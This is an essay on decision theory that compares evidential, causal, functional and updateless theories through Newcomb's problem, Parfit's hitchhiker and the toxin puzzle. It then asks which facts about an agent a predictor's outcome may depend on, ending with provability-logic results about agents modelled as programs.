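# Predictors that know only what an agent would do: are they a realistic model for decision theory?

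## Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories compared here share this rule but differ over which probabilities to use. They agree on what to choose when an act is evidence only for things it causes, but they can disagree when somebody has forecast the act and already acted on the forecast. A predictor is anything that acts on a forecast of what an agent will do, or would do, and the best-known example in decision theory is the one in Newcomb's problem.

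The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). An agent faces two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has gone by the time the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

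| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote very little about the predictor. He asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a being's power to predict, mentioned a run of correct predictions, and suggested that the being might be a friendly creature from another planet with an advanced science. He did not say how accurate it was or how it made its predictions. Later work supplied both details. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), for instance, uses the now common accuracy of 99%. In Nozick's comments on letters from Scientific American readers, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the being predicts by measuring the state of people's brains (or is God, if the reader prefers). Gallow's predictor, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*,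 is an evil genius who scanned the agent's brain several years before the choice.

Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only box B, 37 favoured taking both, and the other 22 proposed a way to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey, 39.0% of them chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

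### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news in expectation. Its probabilities are ordinary conditional ones: how likely is the million, given that the agent one-boxes? Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, whichever way the agent chooses. The expected values are then

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000, which comes to (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

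The first is larger when 2,000,000 × p exceeds 1,001,000, so when p is above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000, and an agent who follows EDT one-boxes. A predictor only just better than a coin would be enough, because the second prize is so small beside the first. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this sum and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that it treats every dollar as worth the same to the agent, and that the cutoff would move otherwise. (Some refinements of EDT, among them Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", lead to two-boxing after all, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. EDT here means the plain version.)

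Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, and its followers take both boxes. They have no quarrel with the arithmetic above. What they reject is the use of conditional probabilities, which measure how strongly an act indicates a full box, when the act can do nothing to fill it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the point as a contrast between producing a good outcome and producing evidence of one. Let q be the agent's probability, before choosing, that box B is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so the same q belongs in both sums:

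- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the value of q. The predictor's accuracy no longer appears in the calculation, and causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel hold that even a predictor certain to be right would not change the result.

Nozick supported this side with a case without a predictor. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in one's middle thirties and a bent for scholarship. The son would be happier as a scholar than as a professional baseball player, whether or not he has the disease, but he chooses baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that the carrier is his father. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career cannot affect who his father is. He also cautioned that whatever makes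 one of two parallel cases easy and the other hard may be a reason to decide them differently.

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists agree that they do, but usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality, and that an agent who takes both boxes and finds box B empty would have done even worse by leaving box A behind.

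### Choosing for every copy of the calculation

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure, the method or program by which she arrives at her actions, wherever anything runs or models it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither influences the other, but unless one is faulty, both will show 7,336. On this account, a reliable predictor has accurately modeled the agent's procedure, mentally or on paper, and has already seen its output. When an agent who follows FDT considers two-boxing, she therefore imagines that the prediction matches. She compares "I one-box and box B is 99% likely to be full" with "I two-box and box B is 99% likely to be empty", and one-boxes.

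EDT gives the same answer as FDT here, but the two differ on Nozick's scholar. Because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning, the son holds his parentage fixed under FDT, as he would under CDT, and goes to graduate school. Under plain EDT he chooses baseball. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. They admit that FDT has a gap. A given procedure with a given input produces its output by logical necessity, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about that. They regard the difficulty as technical, but a sceptic could fairly answer that it is central to the theory.

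Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to take the place of a program that has access to its own source code, S, and to an input X made up of all its memories and sensory data. The program asks what would follow if S, given X, returned one output instead of another, in every place where something runs S or computes the same thing by other means. It does not first use X to revise its probabilities. A later version, which McAllister (2011) set out formally, chooses all the outputs together. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

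EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

where U(E) is the value of a history and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the program implements f. It picks the mapping with the highest total and, when an input arrives, returns whatever that mapping assigns to it. Such a mapping is a policy: a complete list of what an agent would do, or with what probability, after each thing it might observe. UDT, then, is the view that one should act on the policy that looks best before any observation. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe before choosing, and UDT leads to one-boxing for much the same reason as FDT.

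*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises the differences in three expressions. In these, D is the act, R is the rule that produces the act, O is what the agent has observed and U is utility. The operator "do" marks a variable whose value someone sets from outside rather than learns.

- EDT maximises E[U | D = d, O]
- CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d), O]
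- FDT maximises E[U | do(R = r)]

The last line differs from the second because the agent sets a rule instead of a single act, and because the line omits O. It also relies on a wider, logical notion of cause, under which setting one's own rule also sets the rule of an exact twin. Omitting O makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but it determines the answer in the next case.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

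Parfit (1984) described a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other motorist would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The driver cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Once home he would gain nothing by paying, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay. The motorist sees this, and the driver spends the night in the desert. Lenders and employers who pay in advance are in the motorist's position, because they must perform first and judge whether the other side will perform later, when nothing compels it.

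Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes of Parfit's case and add the figures it lacked. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw there. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

In the city, a follower of CDT keeps the money, since the rescue is over and paying cannot bring it about. A follower of EDT keeps it too. She already knows that she is safe, so paying would be news of nothing except a lighter purse. Under FDT and UDT the agent pays, because the same procedure, or the same line of the policy, settled in the desert whether the driver would stop. Take a rescue without payment as zero, and suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time about payers and non-payers alike. An agent who would pay then expects

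0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

and an agent who would not pay expects

0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000.

Being the sort of agent who pays is worth $979,010 on average. The break-even accuracy is about 0.50025, slightly lower than in Newcomb's problem because a payer the driver misjudges keeps her $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the hitchhiker problem is Newcomb's problem with a glass box B. The agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes when B is empty, the expected value is $990,010 for an agent who would take only B when both are full and $11,000 for one who would take both. These are the hitchhiker's figures with $1,001,000 added to each, so the difference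 is again $979,010. Many people still feel that one should pay the driver but take both glass boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about these cases deserve little trust. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an updateless version of CDT would also one-box here, so the verdict comes from the part of FDT that ignores the observation and doesn't require its logical notion of cause.

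Some people agree that it is advantageous to be an agent who pays but deny that paying is rational. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and that the later act is still irrational. Causal decision theorists can likewise say that an agent with enough warning of Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is still a mistake when the time comes.

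### What the driver knows

The hitchhiker case helps to distinguish an action, a policy and a decision procedure, which are easily confused. Handing over $1,000 at the cash machine is an action. "In the city, pay; if the driver leaves, start walking" is a policy, and each of its clauses is a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. The agent has both dispositions while still in the desert, although only one of the two situations will arise. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two glass boxes, the agent may see that box B is full or that it is empty, and in either case she can take one box or both, so there are four possible policies. The predictor's rule for filling box B depends on only one clause of her policy.

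Three passengers could have the same policy, and so act alike in every situation, while using different decision procedures. One works out by FDT that she should pay. Another learned as a child to keep promises and never calculates. The third is a robot that looks up "city" in a table and finds "pay". They would also differ in their internal states, meaning all the facts about an agent beyond its policy, such as its beliefs, intentions, code, brain activity and facial expression.

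A driver who knows only policies treats the three alike. Parfit's motorist judges by blushes and tone of voice, so an honest passenger who blushes whenever a stranger looks at him may not get a ride. The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares detects lies, but a passenger who sincerely believes he will pay, and then changes his mind at the cash machine, is not lying. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this case out by assuming agents clever enough to know what they would do in the city, and then describe the driver as helping if and only if she predicts payment. Some of Gardner's correspondents hoped to exploit a similar gap between intention and action by resolving to take one box in time for the predictor to notice, then changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. That is true if the predictor knows what they will finally do, but it need not be true if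 the predictor reads their present intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to her forecast of the decision, not to how the agent reaches it. Theorists usually imagine predictors as knowing only what an agent would do, which makes the problem extensional (any two agents who would behave alike get the same outcome). Actual predictors have to work from evidence they can obtain, such as a face, a record of past conduct or a program's code, whether they simulate the agent's reasoning or rely on a trait that tends to go with the choice. They may respond to that evidence even where it has no bearing on what the agent would do. How closely do they resemble the imagined predictor? And if the resemblance is poor, how much should it count in a theory's favour that its followers do well against her?

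## Which facts about an agent an outcome can depend on

In any decision problem, something settles what the agent gets, and it can do so by drawing on more or fewer facts about her. There are four levels:

- At the level of action, the outcome depends only on what the agent has done so far. A vending machine works this way.
- At the level of policy, it depends on what she would do in any situation, including situations that lie ahead and situations that never arise.
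- At the level of the decision procedure, it also depends on how she arrives at her actions. Someone might pay her for having calculated, or for having trusted her gut.
- At the level of physical or mental state, it can depend on anything else about her, such as her genes, her pulse, or what she believed at noon.

An agent's physical state determines her procedure, and her procedure determines her policy. Her policy determines her actions, together with what she observes and any randomness in her choices. A problem therefore belongs to the lowest level whose facts are enough to determine her chances of each outcome. A problem is extensional if her policy is enough to determine those chances.

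An agent's action and her policy differ in when a predictor can respond to them. Newcomb's predictor moves before the agent does, so it cannot respond to the action itself, however accurate its forecast. It has to rely on something already true of the agent, namely that she will take one box or that she will take two. Some decision theorists call a problem "action-determined" only if the outcome depends solely on acts already performed, and Newcomb's problem does not meet that definition.

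### The ordinary model and the policy model

Most work in artificial intelligence assumes that an agent influences her environment only through her actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this model dualistic because it separates the agent from the environment, which contains no other information about her. They consider the assumption accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games. The agent acts, receives an observation and acts again, and the probability of each observation depends only on earlier actions and observations.

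To move up to the level of policy, one has to change what the environment takes as input. Suppose that the problem lasts n steps and that there are finitely many possible observations and actions. A history h is the string of observations so far, and a policy π covers every history at which the agent can act. The environment is then a function e that takes a policy and a history and returns a probability distribution over the next observation:

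e : Π × O^(<n) → ΔO

Here Π is the set of policies, O^(<n) is the set of histories shorter than n, and ΔO is the set of probability distributions over observations. Applying e repeatedly from the empty history gives every complete history a probability, which UDT needs to compare policies.

The ordinary model is the special case in which the only part of π that e uses is the actions the agent has taken, at h and at the shorter histories leading up to it. In the general case, e may use all of π. With four situations and two possible actions in each, there are 16 policies, and e can give each a different result.

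The version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes shows why the extra input, π, matters. Suppose the agent first observes whether box B is "full" or "empty", and the predictor is 99% accurate. Then e(π, start) gives "full" a probability of 0.99 if π(full) is "take only box B", and 0.01 otherwise. When the agent makes this observation, she has not yet done what π(full) prescribes, and if the box is empty she never will, so no record of her past actions could replace π as an input.

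When the boxes are closed, the agent observes nothing informative until she has chosen and sees how much money she got. A function that represents only observations is therefore the same whether a perfect predictor filled the box last week or a cashier watches the agent choose and pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. This difference doesn't matter to someone who evaluates whole policies, as in UDT, but a causal decision theorist thinks it settles whether to take one box or two, and so needs a model that represents what was in the box before the choice.

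Everitt and colleagues offer such a model, which they call physicalistic. It adds a hidden state s, containing information about the agent that she herself cannot reach, and s may influence both her action a and what she then observes, e (a single observation here, no longer the function above). For a single choice the probabilities factor as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

CDT weights each hidden state s by P(s), while EDT weights it by P(s | a), where a is the agent's action. A problem is Newcomb-like when these probabilities differ even though the action does not cause s. Newcomb's problem fits this definition, with the contents of the box as s. So does a problem in which a parasite makes people fond of cats, so that petting a kitten is evidence of infection. The definition requires s to be correlated with the agent's choice, but it does not distinguish a physical state of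 the agent, such as an infection, from something that depends on a forecast of what the agent will do, such as the contents of the box.

MacDermott and colleagues give another reason to base predictions on an agent's policy rather than its action. Suppose that both boxes are glass and that the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. A contrary agent takes only box B when it is empty and takes both boxes when it is full. Either way the prediction is wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable. Suppose instead that she predicts what the agent would do on seeing box B full. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty, and her prediction is correct. MacDermott and colleagues generalise that decision problems should be set up so that accurate predictions depend on the rule by which an agent decides, not on the decision.

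### Swapping the agent

A problem is extensional if replacing the agent with any other that has the same policy, while changing nothing else, leaves the chance of every outcome the same. If the chance of some outcome changes, the problem depends on something about the agent other than its policy.

Clara, Henry and Vera all take only box B when the boxes are closed. Clara calculates by FDT. Henry doesn't calculate at all, but learned as a boy never to take a second helping. We will suppose, improbably, that he would act as Clara would in every possible situation. Vera follows EDT, so she would take both boxes if they were glass and she could see the million. All three believe that they face Newcomb's usual predictor, but what they receive depends on the rule actually used to fill box B. In the table, we assume that every forecast is correct.

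| Who puts the million in box B, and when | Clara | Henry | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: an attendant, after watching the agent leave box A behind | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Policy, in the choice at hand: a predictor, if the agent will leave box A behind | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Policy, in another situation: a predictor, if the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
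| Decision procedure: a predictor, if the agent will calculate expected utilities | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| State: a doctor, if the agent's pulse at noon is below 70 (only Henry's is) | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The test compares Clara and Henry because they share a policy. They receive the same amount under the first three rules and different amounts under the last two. The third rule still passes even though Vera receives $0 under it. She performs the same action as the others but has a different policy, and an extensional problem may treat her differently for that reason.

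The test compares agents' chances, so if a predictor is right 90% of the time about everyone, the problem is extensional even though one one-boxer may leave with a million and another with nothing. It stops being extensional if her accuracy varies between people with the same policy. Suppose Clara one-boxes because of a calculation and Henry out of habit. The predictor is right about Clara 99% of the time, because she can repeat the calculation, but right about Henry only 80% of the time, because she knows little of his upbringing. On average, Clara gets $990,000 and Henry $800,000, although the predictor has no preference between calculation and habit. Even the indifferent predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires that "you one-box predictably", and some people are harder to predict than others.

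Past results also don't show whether a problem passes the test. Suppose there are two genotypes. Vaccine A makes people of both genotypes ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people of the first ill for a month and people of the second ill for only a day. If by chance nobody of the second genotype has ever chosen B, the records will show that everyone who took A was ill for a week and everyone who took B was ill for a month. These records fit perfectly with an extensional problem, in which the outcome depends only on the choice, but a person of the second genotype who knew the facts would be foolish to follow them and choose A. To apply the test, one has to know the mechanism or have tried it on people who share a policy and differ in other ways.

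### What counts as "fair"

Many authors call problems of roughly this kind "fair", on the grounds that an agent can blame a bad result only on what she does. Their definitions of fairness don't all cover the same problems.

One of them defines "decision-determined" problems, in which the mechanism never refers to any property of the agent except what sort of choice she makes in some decision. She must actually face that decision at some point in the problem, before or after the mechanism refers to it. Newcomb's problem qualifies because everyone in it eventually chooses between one box and two. Read strictly, the definition excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, even when the driver is a perfect predictor, because a passenger who would not pay never leaves the desert and so never faces the decision whether to pay. The definition excludes the third rule in the table for the same reason.

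Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They present this as an informal description. It has room for the hitchhiker, provided that behaviour includes what the agent would do in parts of the dilemma she never reaches. A wider definition allows payoffs to depend on choices and policies, as long as they do not depend directly on the algorithm, and it does not limit the policy to one dilemma. A definition in mathematical logic requires that any two agents with the same action obtain the same outcome:

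(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a and b describe what two agents do, and P describes which outcome follows. The agent takes one action in one problem, and the formula doesn't include what she would have done after a different observation. It covers the glass boxes only if we read "action" as "policy".

| Definition | Newcomb's problem, closed boxes | Hitchhiker with a perfect predictor | Payment for behaviour in another dilemma |
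|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-determined | included | excluded, read strictly | excluded, unless the agent also faces that dilemma |
| Behaviour in the dilemma at hand | included | included | excluded |
| Choices and policies | included | included | included |
| Same action, same outcome | included | included only if a policy counts as the action | excluded, unless the policy covers that dilemma |

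The real disagreement is in the last column. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and another who pays if and only if the agent follows EDT. They set both aside as cases in which no decision theory is safe, but the swap test separates them. The first mind reader treats any two agents with the same policy alike, whatever their reasoning, while the second pays only agents that use a particular decision procedure. The first differs from Newcomb's predictor only in paying for a choice the agent would make in a different problem.

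It is hard to say where one story ends and another begins. Suppose that the agent knows she will meet the first mind reader with probability r, and otherwise Newcomb's predictor, and that both forecast perfectly. This is now a single dilemma with two branches, and the expected values are

- one-boxing: (1 − r) × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − r) × 1,000 + r × 1,000,000

Two-boxing is better when r is above about 0.49975. This is not unfair, because the agent chooses a policy knowing what each one pays. The mind reader seems unfair only if the agent deciding about the boxes has not heard of her. The problem is then the agent's ignorance, which the requirement of accurate beliefs already covers. The hitchhiker problem could be split in the same way, into one dilemma in the desert and another in the city, and the driver would then be punishing behaviour in a different dilemma.

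A problem that pays an agent for what it would do in a different dilemma should therefore be classified as extensional. When comparing theories, it may still be sensible to restrict the class to problems where the outcome depends only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but that restriction needs its own defence, because it does not concern how the agent thinks or is built.

"Extensional" is also a safer word than "fair", because a problem can pass the swap test and still seem rigged. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The game still passes the swap test, because the rule is the same for everybody and a CDT agent who chose as the copy did would lose too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's score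 with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they know of no general way to translate a problem aimed at one theory into an equivalent problem aimed at another.

### Choosing alphabetically

The standard example of a prize for a procedure involves an agent who always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a bad way to choose. But suppose a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box labelled A if and only if she expects the agent to choose between boxes A and B alphabetically. An agent who takes A because it comes first gets the $1,000,000, while an agent who takes A because she has heard about the money gets nothing. Both take the same box, so the prize must depend on how they choose.

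Their policies might still differ. If they are offered apples or bananas, the alphabetical chooser takes the apples, and the other agent takes whichever she likes. A predictor could pay anyone who would take the alphabetically first option from each of a thousand menus. That prize depends on policy, and an agent who maximises expected utility can win it if she learns of it in time and thinks it is worth giving up the bananas. As the list of menus grows, fewer agents satisfy the rule without choosing alphabetically, but some always will, at least because a program could store every correct answer in a table. A predictor who refuses to pay that program is still responding to the program's procedure, because the program's choices all satisfy the rule.

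An agent who can rewrite her own code could also win the original prize by installing an instruction to choose alphabetically on this one occasion. Rewriting her code is a sensible action, but it does not make the problem extensional. The predictor still pays based on the code that runs when she chooses, and if she could not rewrite her code, no box she could choose would win her the money.

### The toxin puzzle

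*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a billionaire who offers a prize for an intention. He shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effect. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning. A brain scanner, which you have every reason to trust, detects whether you have the intention. You will receive the money hours before the time for drinking, and you may keep it even if you then change your mind and don't drink.

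The offer is harder to satisfy than it looks. You know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking can then only make you ill for a day. So you expect not to drink, which means you don't intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight also fails, because that is a plan not to drink. The contract forbids the obvious remedies, such as hiring a hitman to punish you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and you can't intend something at will any more than you can believe it at will.

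Two people who leave the vial untouched show where the puzzle belongs. Both would leave it untouched whether or not they found the money in their accounts. At midnight one of them sincerely intended to drink, perhaps from muddled thinking, and she reconsidered at breakfast. The other never intended to. Their policies agree, but only the first is a millionaire, so the outcome depends on mental state. (The ban on hitmen and hypnotists is less of a departure, because hiring someone is an action.)

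If people always did what they intended, the scanner would in effect identify who was going to drink. The puzzle would then be extensional and have the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, since the money would come first and go only to those who would drink afterwards. Kavka rules out this reading. In his story, a private investigator finds that you are the first person to receive the offer or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers. In the variant, the scanner's finding that you intend to drink is evidence that you won't.

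Wapner (2024) replaces the perfect scanner with a lie detector, and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70 to 80% for both true and false statements. If the billionaire pays anyone who claims to have the intention and passes the test, then at 75% accuracy a sincere person can expect $750,000 and a liar $250,000. Both say the same words and neither drinks from the vial, so the payment still depends on mental state, though less than it would with a perfect scanner.

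A reward for believing something can be sorted in the same way. A payment to whoever believes that the sky is green depends on mental state, and an honest observer cannot collect it by trying. If the payment goes instead to whoever would bet on green at even odds, it depends on policy, and anyone willing to lose the bet can collect. Only the second rule pays a person who believes that the sky is blue but, for the money, would act in every situation as though it were green. Some philosophers would deny that she still believes the sky is blue if she never acts on that belief. On their view the two rules differ much less, so the level of a problem can depend on what one thinks a belief is.

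### Coins, clocks and blushes

An agent may also decide by tossing a coin. Suppose the predictor knows that the agent will take only box B with probability q, cannot foresee the toss, and fills the box with the same probability q. The agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), or $500,500 for a fair coin. One agent who tosses a fair coin may leave with $1,001,000 and another with nothing. The problem is still extensional, because a policy includes the probabilities of actions and both agents had the same chances. MacDermott and colleagues reach the same result by treating the coin as something the agent observes before acting. The agent's policy is then "heads, one box; tails, both", and the predictor knows this policy but not how the coin will land.

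Nozick's own predictor was stricter. A footnote to his 1969 essay specifies that it leaves box B empty if it predicts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. A coin-tosser who ends up taking one box therefore gets nothing, while a person who takes one box without a coin gets a million. So Nozick's original problem is not fair if fairness means that the same action always brings the same reward. It may be fair if rewards can also depend on the probability of each action, since the coin-tosser has a different policy. To tell whether the outcome also depends on the agent's procedure, we would need to know how the predictor treats someone who tosses a coin out of nervousness but takes only box B however it lands.

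In an old problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, Death predicts which of two cities an agent will be in and waits for her there. If she chooses by tossing a truly random coin, she has an even chance of escape. A pseudorandom source does not help her, because it follows a fixed rule, and Death can work out the sequence even though it looks patternless to her. If her policy is "each city with probability one half", then Death is using facts beyond her policy. But if the source is part of the agent, she was always going to produce that particular answer, so her policy is to go to one of the cities, even though she does not know which. The second description seems better. It means that Death's prediction depends only on her policy, but also that an agent may be unable to discover her own policy by reflection.

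A charge for thinking time is harder to classify. Clara and Henry both take only box B, but Clara needs ten minutes to work it out, and if the room costs a dollar a minute, she leaves with less money. One could say that the charge depends on her procedure. One could also count each second of waiting as an action, so that Clara's policy begins with 600 such actions and no longer matches Henry's. Then the charge depends only on what she does. This works for delays that can be seen from outside, but not for two robots that answer at the same instant after using different amounts of electricity. Every actual agent uses some resources to think, so no actual problem is perfectly extensional, and the practical question is whether the value of those resources is small compared with the other stakes.

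The same repair, if taken too far, makes the swap test impossible to fail. Parfit's driver was stranded because he blushed. If blushing is one of his actions, a motorist who responds to blushes is responding to his policy. By that reasoning, his pulse, the pattern a brain scanner records, and everything else anyone could detect about him also belong to his policy. To keep the test meaningful, one has to limit actions to what the decision procedure selects. The driver selects whether to pay but not whether to blush, so a motorist who responds to blushes meets the definition only if people who would act alike are all equally likely to blush.

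## What can be proved when outcomes depend only on actions

In an extensional problem, an agent's policy determines her chances of every outcome. If there are finitely many policies, one of them is at least as good as all the others, whoever is choosing. A theory that always led to the best policy would be the right theory for these problems. Research on agents that are computer programs shows that no such theory exists, although a version of UDT is optimal in a weaker sense.

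### A universe that runs the agent

Suppose the universe is a computer program, U, that returns a utility. The agent is a smaller program, A, inside U that returns an action. U runs A whenever it needs the agent's action as an input. In the example from Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, U returns 5 if A returns 1, and 10 otherwise. Newcomb's problem takes only a slightly longer program. U predicts the agent's choice by running A, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the result is "one box". It then runs A again to determine what the agent takes. Both runs give the same result because A contains no randomness.

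The agent knows the source code of both programs, but it can't run U to find out what will happen, because U would run A, which would run U again, and neither would ever finish. Instead, the agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if A returns 1, then U returns 5", and chooses the action with the best proven result.

These statements can mislead, because in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, then "if it takes one box, it will get $31" is true, and so is "if it takes one box, it will get a trillion dollars." An agent that proved in advance that it would take both boxes could therefore prove anything about taking one. Slepnev's agent guards against this by also searching for proofs that it will not take a given action. If it finds one, it takes that action. If the agent's axioms prove only true statements, it will never find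 such a proof, because taking the action would make the proven statement false.

General theorems are easier to prove if formulas replace programs. The formulas come from provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. In this logic, □X means "Peano arithmetic proves X", where Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the system of rules for reasoning with □. A universe is a list of statements, one for each outcome from best to worst, of which exactly one is true. An agent is a similar list with one statement for each action. The agent's statements may mention the universe only inside a □, so its action can depend on what PA proves about the universe but not directly on what happens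 there. The definitions are circular because the agent and the universe depend on each other, but a theorem of GL guarantees that every agent of this kind has exactly one action in every such universe.

Benja Fallenstein, who proved several of the results below, calls a decision problem provably extensional if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a is the list of statements about which action the first agent takes, b is the corresponding list for the second agent, and a ↔ b means that the lists match. P is the decision problem, a universe with a slot for an agent, and P(a) is the list of statements about which outcome follows when the first agent fills the slot. The arrow → means "if, then". GL ⊢ means that GL proves what comes after it, which is the "same action, same outcome" definition of fairness. Provability matters because an agent that reasons by proof can't use a fact it can't prove.

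The condition certainly holds if the agent's action never appears inside a □ in P, which means that the universe runs the agent and uses no other information about it. It can fail if the universe rewards an agent for what can be proved about it. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, while another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so both take action 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it can prove that the first agent takes action 1 but not that the second does. A universe that rewards an agent only if PA proves it will take action 1 therefore rewards only the first.

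Agents in this model make one choice and observe nothing beforehand, but an action can be the choice of a whole policy. With two glass boxes and a perfect predictor, both policies that take only box B when it is full yield $1,000,000, always taking both boxes yields $1,000, and the contrary agent's policy yields nothing. Only these four payoffs matter. In general, let f(i) be the outcome of action i. In an extensional problem, f is the same for every agent, however it thinks, so an agent seems to need only to find the action with the best outcome.

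### A problem built against one theory

For any theory, however, there is an extensional problem in which an agent that follows the theory does not get the best available payoff. The idea comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by drnickbone about timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. A truthful predictor presents Newcomb's two boxes. She says that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent made the same choice it will make, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow that reasoning, so it knows that box B is full, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A contained nearly a million dollars, the CDT agent would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

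Like the game with the copied FDT agent, this problem passes the swap test, because the predictor never checks who is choosing.

The same construction works against any theory T in the provability model, as long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T works as follows:

1. Compute the action b that T recommends in this very problem.
2. Compare b with the action a of the agent actually facing the problem.
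3. If a and b differ, give the agent the best outcome. If they are the same, give it the second-best.

In symbols, the statement for the best outcome is ¬(a ↔ b), the one for the second-best is a ↔ b, and those for any worse outcomes are always false. The first step looks circular, because the problem refers to T's behaviour in a problem that isn't yet complete. To avoid this, we first put b in both places, as T's recommendation and as the agent's action. GL guarantees that some b agrees with what T does in the resulting universe. We then keep that b as T's recommendation and let a, the agent's action, be that of any agent.

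In the finished problem, a never appears inside a □, so the problem is provably extensional. An agent that follows T takes action b and gets the second-best outcome. If b is action 1, for example, a program that simply takes action 2 gets the best outcome. So no theory in this model gets the best available outcome in every provably extensional problem.

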